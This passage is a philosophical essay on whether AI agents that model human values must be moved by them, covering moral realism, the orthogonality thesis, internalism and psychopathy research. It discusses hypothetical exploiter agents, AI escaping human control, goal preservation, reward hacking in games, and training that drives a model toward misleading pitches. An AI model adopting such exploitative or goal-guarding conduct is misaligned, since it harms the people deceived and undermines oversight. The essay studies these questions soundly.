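Harman may have meant a stricter comparison, in which the children do exactly what they did and only the wrongness is missing. The passer-by would still think the act wrong. Sturgeon grants this but argues that protons fail the equivalent test. If the physicist's background theory were wildly mistaken, and vapour trails did not indicate protons, he would still have thought he saw a proton.

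This reply may show that moral facts are no more suspect than protons, but an agent deciding what to store has a different concern. It needs to know whether a moral fact would improve its predictions given everything else in its model. Let N be all the non-moral facts about a situation, M the moral facts and E an event that the agent wants to predict. If moral facts cannot change without a change in the non-moral facts, then N determines M, and

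P(E | N, M) = P(E | N)

An agent that knew all the natural facts would gain nothing by adding moral facts. The handout lists a similar worry, that wherever a moral explanation seems plausible, the underlying natural facts provide a good explanation without it.

No real agent has all of N, however, so a moral description might be useful as a summary. *Moral Explanations* gives the example of a historian who says that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise. The word "injustice" summarizes countless beatings, forced sales and separated families. Like the patterns that Dennett calls real, such a summary is useful if it predicts well for its length.

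### Interests that have effects before anyone recognises them

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) offers a theory of why moral facts might have predictive power. It starts with what is good for a single person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels ill and craves a glass of milk, but he doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he had full information and reasoned perfectly about means and ends, he would want his actual self to want clear liquids. Railton concludes that clear liquids are in Lonnie's interest because of facts about his body and his circumstances.

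Lonnie's interest affects what he later wants. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a familiar 7-Up sign, drinks several bottles and feels better. After more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without learning why they help. A shopkeeper could profit from his craving for milk just by recording what ill tourists ask for. If the shopkeeper also knew what was good for them, he could predict that experienced travellers would stop buying milk. He would need to know about dehydration to do this, but he could make the prediction without thinking that Lonnie's health gave him any reason to act.

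Railton holds that, roughly, an arrangement is morally right to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it with all the relevant information and with the interests of everyone affected counted equally. He expects a society that heavily discounts some group's interests to have a potential for unrest. Morale may fall and authority may weaken while everyone still believes the society is just. A forecaster who relied on people's beliefs about justice, as the laboratory did for its petition, would miss these early signs.

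If Railton is right, an agent that predicts unrest may be tracking injustice under a description such as "unmet needs". On his theory, the moral fact consists in the relevant natural features, so a model that contains those features contains the moral fact, just as a model that tracks H₂O tracks water even if it has no word for water. The agent might never recognize that what it tracks is injustice. Harman argues that being able to wonder whether an act with certain natural features is right does not prove that rightness is something other than those features, since someone can sensibly wonder whether water is H₂O even though it is.

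But rightness in Railton's sense is unlikely to be the best predictor of unrest. Suppose a factory cuts the pay of 100 engineers it cannot replace and 100 cleaners it can, and the cut harms each of them equally. Rightness gives both groups the same weight, but a manager forecasting disruption will give the engineers much more because they can stop production.

Railton himself says that unrest depends on a group's ability to mobilise. He notes that plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years, and that children and future generations cannot mobilise effectively. Pigs cannot mobilise either. An agent that learned about interests only by predicting resistance would therefore learn least about the beings it could most safely exploit. Railton also calls his historical account "impossibly sketchy" and does not claim to know how well the theory predicts.

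Even an agent that uses moral concepts explicitly may not treat them as reasons. Railton describes a character from Hume, the Sensible Knave, who breaks his word, cheats and steals whenever it suits him. This Knave readily agrees that his attitude is unjust, but asks, "But what is that to me?" He also distinguishes people who are just from people who only seem so, and uses the distinction in his calculations. It could be profitable, since an official who only seems just may take a bribe if nobody is watching. (Whether recognising a moral fact can by itself move an agent to act is a further question.)

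### Are normative truths necessary for making decisions?

In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, David Enoch (2007) argues that normative truths, meaning truths about reasons and values, are indispensable to deliberation. He defends them on that basis, without claiming that they help to explain or predict anything, and holds that they are not reducible to natural facts.

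His main example is a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy. Someone who deliberates about this does not feel that she is picking arbitrarily, as she might pick one of many identical boxes of cereal. She is trying to make the right choice, which seems to presuppose that there is something to get right. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the argument in roughly this form:

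1. If something is indispensable to a project that we cannot rationally give up, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. Deliberation is such a project.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

Enoch bases this argument on an analogy with science. He says we are justified in believing in electrons because our best explanations refer to them and because explaining things is also a project we cannot rationally give up.

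A purely instrumental agent may not deliberate in the sense that premise 3 requires. It compares actions, and it can be wrong about which one would best serve its goals. But it judges actions by those goals and never has to ask whether the goals are worth having. The expected utility formula takes how much the agent values each outcome as given, with no term for whether the agent should value it that much.

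Lenman (2014) argues in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation* that people could manage with something similar to deliberation, which he calls "schmeliberation". A person who schmeliberates judges her options by everything she happens to care about, such as her happiness, her family and justice, and is indifferent to any further normative truths. Her choice of career is still not arbitrary, because a bad one could leave her poor, bored and miserable. Lenman thinks that schmeliberating would feel just like deliberating, so the experience of deliberation is no evidence that it requires more than schmeliberation does.

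Enoch saw that if deliberation is only finding suitable means to one's ends, no agent can give it up, but it may not require irreducibly normative truths. Deliberation understood as a search for such truths does require them, but an agent may be able to do without it. He looks for an account that avoids both problems, and argues that people cannot simply let their desires settle what to do because, while deliberating, they know that these are only their desires. This argument does not obviously apply to an agent that never questions its goals. In *Taking Morality Seriously*, a review of Enoch's 2011 book of the same title, Sepielli reports that Enoch traces the need to deliberate to our being "essentially deliberative creatures". An agent that only calculates means to fixed ends might not be such a creature.

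Enoch's argument is also open to doubt as an account of human deliberation. Sepielli compares the feeling that there are objectively right answers to the way a stick looks bent in water. Someone who believes the feeling is an illusion can have it without being committed to such answers, just as she can see the stick as bent without thinking that it is.

Worsnip objects to the support for premise 1. People who explain things routinely infer the existence of whatever their best explanations refer to. If they are entitled to explain things, they are entitled to that inference. But people who deliberate about their careers don't infer the existence of whatever deliberation presupposes. Only philosophers do that, and they could stop without giving up deliberation. The justification for believing in electrons therefore does not extend to normative truths. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*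 (2026) goes further, suggesting that normative knowledge may be neither necessary nor sufficient for settling deliberation.

Even if Enoch's argument succeeded, it would not show that deliberators must represent moral status. An egoist could believe it is an objective, irreducible truth that he has reason to promote only his own good. He would then have a normative truth to guide his deliberation, as premise 3 requires, without attributing moral status to anyone he exploits.

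### Is an agent irrational if it misses a moral fact?

If a pig matters for its own sake, an agent whose model omits this is ignorant of something. One might object that such an agent cannot be fully rational, because a fully rational agent would have a complete model of the world.

A model of the world might be complete for prediction, meaning that no addition would improve any forecast, or complete in the sense that it contains every truth. If nihilism is correct, a model that is complete for prediction omits no moral truths, because there are none. If Railton is correct, a model with all the natural facts already contains the moral truths. If Enoch is correct, a model could predict everything that will happen and still omit every truth about what anyone has reason to do.

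Instrumental rationality does not require completeness in the second sense, because an agent need not know truths that make no difference to its goals. A walker deciding whether to take an umbrella is not irrational for failing to count the trees in the park. Railton says that, from the standpoint of instrumental reason, forming beliefs is one activity among others, and an agent's reasons for doing it come from its ends.

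Railton gives the example of a man who has confused his memories of two old acquaintances and so holds contradictory beliefs. Checking all his beliefs for consistency would take enormous effort, and this contradiction may never affect anything he does. Railton compares looking for it to leaving suburban New Jersey to hunt alligators in a Georgia swamp, on the off chance of being stranded there unarmed one day. In the same way, a model of the world can be defective because it omits a moral fact, and the agent can still have no instrumental reason to add it. An agent does have such a reason if its own goal refers to moral status, as when it aims to harm nothing that matters for its own sake.

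A defender of the objection could reply that moral facts differ from trivia because they give every rational agent a reason to act, whatever it wants, so an agent that missed them would be missing reasons. But this reply assumes a richer conception of rationality than the argument about exploitation uses, and the exploiter's ignorance is no evidence for that conception. Railton rejects that conception and holds that moral requirements apply even to people who have no instrumental reason to obey them, so the Knave can act wrongly without being irrational.

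### Simulations that might matter themselves

An agent could also create a being with moral status without representing it as one. The detailed models of people that worried Kumar and Garrabrant carry this risk. Suppose an exploiter tests messages on a cell-by-cell simulation of a woman's brain, and one of the messages would terrify her. Something in the simulation then plays the role that terror would play in her, making the simulated heart race and leaving a simulated memory.

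Philosophers disagree about whether anything in the simulation would feel terror. Functionalists have reason to think so, because they hold that having a mind depends on how a system's states interact, whatever the system is made of. Others hold that feeling depends on biology, and that simulating a brain no more produces feeling than simulating a storm makes anything wet. The simulation's behaviour cannot settle the dispute, because it would plead for the messages to stop either way.

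Whether the simulation can suffer would also make no difference to the exploiter's predictions about the real woman, so an agent that keeps only what improves prediction would have no reason to find out. Yet if the simulation can suffer, most of the harm might occur before the exploiter contacts anyone. Testing a million messages on it, of which one in a hundred is terrifying, would cause 10,000 episodes of terror.

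Simpler models raise less concern. The network that predicted players' choices in the bandit task summarised each game in ten numbers, and it is hard to believe that these felt anything. A mentalistic model can record that a woman fears losing her job without containing any fear, just as a novel about her can. By contrast, Nozick's Martians, who predict people from physics alone, would have to calculate the workings of a stockbroker's entire nervous system. An exploiter that avoided psychological concepts in this way would be more likely than one that reasoned about beliefs and desires to create a being that can suffer.

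## From representing human values to being moved by them

Suppose a seller knows what his customers want and what would be good for them. He can make a misleading pitch, which succeeds with probability 0.9, or an honest one, which succeeds with probability 0.6. Each sale earns him 10. The buyer loses 5 if the pitch misled her and gains 3 if it didn't. If he values only his profit, the misleading pitch is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to him and the honest one 0.6 × 10 = 6, so he chooses the misleading pitch. If he values only her welfare, the misleading pitch is worth 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5 and the honest one 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so he chooses the honest pitch.

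The table adds a seller who values both equally and one who wants to hurt her.

| What the seller values | Misleading pitch | Honest pitch |
|---|---|---|
| His profit | 9 | 6 |
| Her welfare | −4.5 | 1.8 |
| Both equally | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Her harm | 4.5 | −1.8 |

Like the two dress sellers, these four sellers share one world model, but their model also includes figures for what the customer gains and loses. The spiteful seller needs those figures as much as the kind one does, because without them he could not tell which pitch would hurt her. An agent that represents what people value may therefore want them to have it or not.

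Caring about her may not be enough to protect her either. Suppose the seller counts each unit of her welfare as w units of his own profit. He prefers the honest pitch only if 6 + 1.8w is greater than 9 − 4.5w, that is, if w is above about 0.48. A seller who sincerely cares about her welfare, but only 40% as much as his profit, will still mislead her.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow proves a general version of this result. Whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second. For example, suppose the seller values making no sale at 0 and making an honest sale at 1. He will mislead her if he values a misleading sale at more than two thirds, and be honest if he values it at less. The theorem does not establish which desires an agent is likely to have. Gallow considers it a fair concern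 that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

The separation of knowledge from desire goes back to Hume. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, quotes a passage in which Hume allows only two ways for a passion to be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. The seller's greed would be unreasonable in the first way if he were chasing a bonus that nobody had offered, and in the second if the misleading pitch sold less. If he has his facts right, his greed is not unreasonable by Hume's test.

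Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and intentions by their "direction of fit". Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, give the example of someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday. A belief should change if it doesn't match the world, but she has no reason to drop her intention just because she hasn't been shopping yet, and she tries to make the world match it. Similarly, if the seller learns that a pitch will cost the buyer 5, he may have to correct his beliefs but not his wish for money.

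Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that intelligence can accompany almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Hume's view supports the thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

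Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on separating values from biases, defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He points out that the original thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal could be so complicated that checking it left no time for anything else. He argues that, apart from such goals, highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any final goal.

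The easiest way to argue for this is to replace one utility function with another, as the table does. But people and neural networks don't have a separate utility function to replace, so Armstrong also asks what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe. They would have to believe that there is some goal no efficient agent could have, and that even a society with a million years, enormous resources and a thorough knowledge of AI would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal. The society's members would not need to share the goal, since they might be working under a threat of destruction. It is hard to see why they could never build a competent seller that was indifferent to its customers.

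The possibility of such an agent does not show how likely it is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from the claim that hostile AI is possible to the claim that it is likely. Armstrong's practical claim is only that developers cannot rely on high intelligence to give a system good goals.

### Does moral judgement move the judge?

One might object that the profit-seeker has missed a fact, namely that misleading people is wrong, and that he would care if he grasped it. The claim that he would care relies on motivational internalism, which in its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists think that someone could make this judgement and feel no motivation.

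Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that intelligence would guarantee moral behaviour only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them will act on them. He calls this a "tall order". Even if all three conditions held, people would be safe only if the moral truth favoured them. Häggström cites a scenario from Bostrom in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximised. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, might then replace humans with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

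Philosophers disagree about each part. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If the answers were independent, about 27% would favour both realism and internalism, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the share smaller.

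Wallace and Kiesewetter's account of practical reason helps explain why it is hard to hold both that moral judgements motivate and that they are discoveries of independent facts. Expressivists hold that moral judgements express desires or plans, so they can easily explain why these judgements motivate. But on that view the judgements are not discoveries, and an agent could not acquire them just by learning more. Realists can treat moral judgements as discoveries, but find it harder to explain how a discovery can produce an intention.

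Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can override the motivation it provides. Suppose the seller judges that misleading people is wrong, and this makes each misleading sale worth 2 less to him. The misleading pitch is still worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, compared with 6 for the honest one. His judgement would have to reduce the value of a misleading sale by more than 3.33 for him to choose the honest pitch.

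Strong internalism has a more basic limitation, which shows in how it treats amoralists. An amoralist, such as Hume's Sensible Knave, understands morality well in theory and may give excellent ethical advice, but feels no motivation to follow it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such people could exist. They say that an amoralist who calls something wrong is not making a sincere moral judgement, perhaps because she means only that other people call it wrong.

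Dung concludes that internalism restricts what we may call a moral judgement, and does not predict what intelligent agents will do. An AI that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone would not refute internalism, because internalists could deny that it had sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This reply is convincing in the case of an exploiter, which can predict what people will condemn without making moral judgements itself. An internalist might insist that the exploiter lacks some moral knowledge, but its predictions could still be just as accurate.

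### What psychopathy can show

Psychopaths are the usual candidates for real amoralists, but the evidence about their moral knowledge is mixed. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study by the psychologist James Blair. He found that psychiatric patients in the legal category of psychopathic disorder had difficulty distinguishing moral transgressions, such as hitting a classmate, from breaches of convention, such as talking out of turn. If psychopaths cannot draw this distinction, they may lack moral understanding as well as concern.

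However, the test may not measure moral understanding. It is based on the assumption that moral rules are serious, protect people's welfare and hold regardless of what an authority says. *Psychopaths and blame* gives examples in which these features do not occur together. Pinching someone hurts them but is plausibly less serious than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour. A rule against punching people is clearly moral, yet boxers can give up their right not to be punched.

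Other studies have asked people about moral dilemmas. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) state their finding in their title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. An externalist would expect this if some people know what is right but are less moved by it. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to a victim's distress. When the researchers asked separately about physical harm and emotional distress, they found that psychopathy affected people's judgements.

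*Beyond Trolleyology* discusses a study that comes closer to what an exploiter needs to know. The researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and asked others whether society would find it acceptable. If people high in psychopathy differed from others only because they misunderstood society's norms, psychopathy should have been related to both kinds of answer in the same way. The results suggested that misunderstanding explained part of the difference and personal standards another part.

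These results do not identify anyone with perfect moral understanding and no moral motivation. Some of the studies measured psychopathic traits in the general population, where few people are clinical psychopaths. Better data could not settle whether internalism is true either, because an internalist can always say that a psychopath who gives the right answers does not mean them. The evidence can still show how closely understanding and concern go together in humans. They seem to be connected, but loosely enough that some people know others would condemn an action and still find it acceptable.

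### Can reason require means without requiring ends?

Kantians object to treating the seller's calculation as a complete account of practical reason. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published 1997), Korsgaard argues that reason cannot require people to take suitable means unless it also requires them to have certain ends. If she is right, purely instrumental rationality is incoherent as a theory of what people ought to do.

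Part of Korsgaard's argument is that a rule can guide people only if they can fail to follow it. Hubin illustrates this with the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands only what his subjects are going to do anyway. When the prince cannot help yawning, the king orders him to yawn. Such orders don't guide anyone, because nobody acts differently on account of them. On Korsgaard's reading of Hume, a person's ends are whatever he actually pursues. A seller who wanted money but made the honest pitch out of embarrassment would then have had the honest pitch as his end, so he could not have failed to serve his ends.

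A follower of Hume can avoid this by distinguishing what the seller really wants from what he does. But Korsgaard argues that the theory then requires him to pursue what he really wants, which goes beyond advice about means.

Hubin replies that this supposed addition only restates the theory. He imagines Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to avoid conflict because she thinks this will help, but only standing up to her mother would. We can use the instrumental principle to criticise what she pursues in light of what she values, so the principle isn't empty. Hubin accepts that the theory also includes a claim that isn't about means, namely that an agent's reasons come ultimately from what she values. He thinks critics misunderstand the theory when they demand a further foundation for it.

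The dispute is about whether the seller has a genuine reason to act as he does. If Korsgaard is right, his wish for money may give him no reason to mislead anyone. But he can calculate that the misleading pitch earns more and use it, and the buyer still loses 5.

Kantians can add that the norms of practical reason are part of what makes someone a rational agent, so coherent agency might rule out exploiting others. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that the Roman emperor Caligula could have been thoroughly coherent while seeking to cause as much suffering as possible. The spiteful seller in the table also wants to cause suffering, though on a smaller scale, and his two figures are consistent. A Kantian may still call him irrational, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only his skill at prediction and planning.

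Bostrom makes the same point with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could be excellent at planning whether or not the preference is irrational.

### Would a sufficiently intelligent agent question its goals?

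Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that planning ability may not be separable from reflection on goals. They criticize the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity because it would escape human control and could have any goal. To escape control, they say, an AI would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider what matters. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, may let the child win because the point is for both to enjoy the game. The orthogonality thesis seems true only of instrumental intelligence, which serves a fixed goal.

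Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an advanced program for the board game Go. People who fear such systems imagine the program realising that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think so far beyond the board could never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. The same question applies to an agent that exploits people through elaborate schemes. If it understands its victims' lives well enough to plan around them, it can presumably ask whether money is worth the harm.

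Häggström agrees that it could ask, but distinguishes considering a thought from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, though it can understand the idea. An agent needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and its standard is its present goal. If the profit-seeking seller came to care only about his customers, he would make honest pitches and earn 6 per customer instead of 9, so the change is a mistake when judged by profit. The seller who cares only about the buyer's welfare would likewise refuse to become a profit-seeker, because his pitches would then be worth −4.5 to her instead of 1.8.

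An agent can sometimes serve its present goal by giving that goal up. Suppose customers could reliably detect a seller's values and bought only from sellers who cared about them. A profit-seeker would earn nothing if he kept his goal and 6 per customer if he changed it, so changing it would be the more profitable choice. Häggström gives the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips and meets a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The more powerful AI promises to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first adopts its goal, and to destroy it if it refuses. In both cases, the agent has a reason to change its goal without discovering that the goal was wrong.

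Part of Häggström's argument is hard to test because he can explain away any apparent counterexample. If an AI did give up its goal of making paperclips after moral reflection, he would say that its real goal had always been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He admits that the argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals.

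People seem to change their final goals. Häggström attributes this partly to confusion about what they want, and Dung suggests that an agent's final goals are properly compared with basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. A hunger striker can override the drive for food, but probably still feels it. An agent whose goals are unclear or in conflict could still change a great deal through reflection, but its eventual goals would depend on what it cared about at the start. Müller and Cannon are right that intelligence might bring the ability to reflect on goals, but they do not show that reflection would lead every agent to care about people.

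### Could learning a goal lead to ethics?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to explain why reflection would lead there. He starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal. Telling an AI to make as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether an object 20 nanometres long counts as a paperclip, and whether paperclips still count if nobody is left to use them. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its final goal is.

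Hume's view seems to make it impossible to learn final goals. Learning requires a standard of correctness, and any standard that could correct a final goal looks like the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as a standard that is too formal to be a goal itself. The agent adjusts its beliefs and tentative goals until they fit together, and all of them remain open to revision.

Petersen then argues that a coherent agent must take account of other agents' goals. It has to plan with its future selves, and since software can copy and split itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between the agent's earlier versions and the people who designed it. The designers' intentions help to settle what the agent's goal means, and their goals are connected with those of other people. Petersen thinks that making all these goals cohere would plausibly amount to ethical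 reasoning, which would lead the system to conclude, among other things, that paperclips should be useful.

To support the part about future selves, Petersen returns to the man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a similar person, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she is irrational even by instrumental standards, because her goals change twice a week and undermine each other. He may be right, but a seller who wants money every day has no such conflict.

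The inference from consulting other people's goals to sharing them is also weak. Suppose an employer tells the seller to "bring in business", and the seller wonders whether a sale counts if the customer later returns the goods. He may conclude that it doesn't, because the employer wants to keep the money. He has then learned his goal from the employer's intentions, but he has a reason to care about the customer's satisfaction only so far as it prevents returns.

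Petersen thinks his conclusion has only about a 30% chance of being true because it depends on many claims that are each plausible but uncertain. For comparison, an argument with six independent steps, each 82% likely to be right, has about a 30% chance of succeeding. He also allows an exception for simple goals that a system would not need to learn, though he suspects that a superintelligence might be unable to have such a goal. The exception matters here because an exploiter's goal can be as simple as a larger bank balance.

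### Does moral skill come with intelligence?

Even if an agent could understand human values without being moved by them, learning might rarely produce such an agent. Dung discusses a 2020 paper in which Railton, citing evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Such a link might arise in people because a child who does not care what others feel pays them less attention and so learns less about them. If the link is deep enough, an AI with high general intelligence might normally develop moral sensitivity too, and developers could not easily remove it without damaging the AI's other abilities.

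Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals and is compatible with a link between intelligence and moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and still want only to make paperclips. To refute the thesis, one would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to acquire certain abilities.

Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that representing human values doesn't lead a system to be moved by them. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward, sensible or pointless, as long as the rewards are not too rare. In some video games, systems learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing as the designers intended.

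Dung leaves open whether this independence extends to systems that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Perhaps only some rewards can produce such broad competence, which would limit the goals a competent system could have. But it isn't obvious that this limit would favour kindness, since making money in many changing markets seems to demand as much general competence as helping people in many different situations.

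### Goals learned from human text

A more recent objection concerns how developers build AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models acquire roughly human-like goals because they learn by imitating human writing. The essay cites the models' behaviour in conversation as evidence and adds that they do not seem to maximise anything. On this view, a system that learns what people value from their writing will tend to adopt some of those values.

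This claim is about what a certain kind of training produces, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible. But it counts against treating an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, and it gives some reason to expect systems trained on human text to be less alien than a paperclip maximiser.

Human-like goals are not necessarily kind, though. Any of the four sellers in the table could be human. People have written both honest and fraudulent advertisements, and a model that predicts text well must be able to produce both. Later training can also change how often it produces each kind. Suppose a model that imitates human sellers makes misleading pitches 30% of the time. If further training follows the same idealised formula as for sycophancy, with the pitches' success rates as the weights, the misleading share rises to about 39% after one round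 and 96% after ten. This can happen without removing the model's knowledge of honesty or of what its customers value.

*AI Frontiers* raises a similar concern about reasoning models, which begin as ordinary language models and are then trained to reach correct answers through long chains of reasoning. Because this second stage rewards results instead of imitation, the models' goals may drift away from human ones. The essay also points out that being human-like does not stop people from exploiting and fighting one another over scarce resources. It proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, so that cooperation serves their interests. These rights would change the systems' incentives but not their goals. Similarly, if a court made the profit-seeking seller pay 4 for each buyer he misled, the misleading pitch would be worth 0.9 ×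 6 = 5.4, and he would make the honest one without caring about the buyer.
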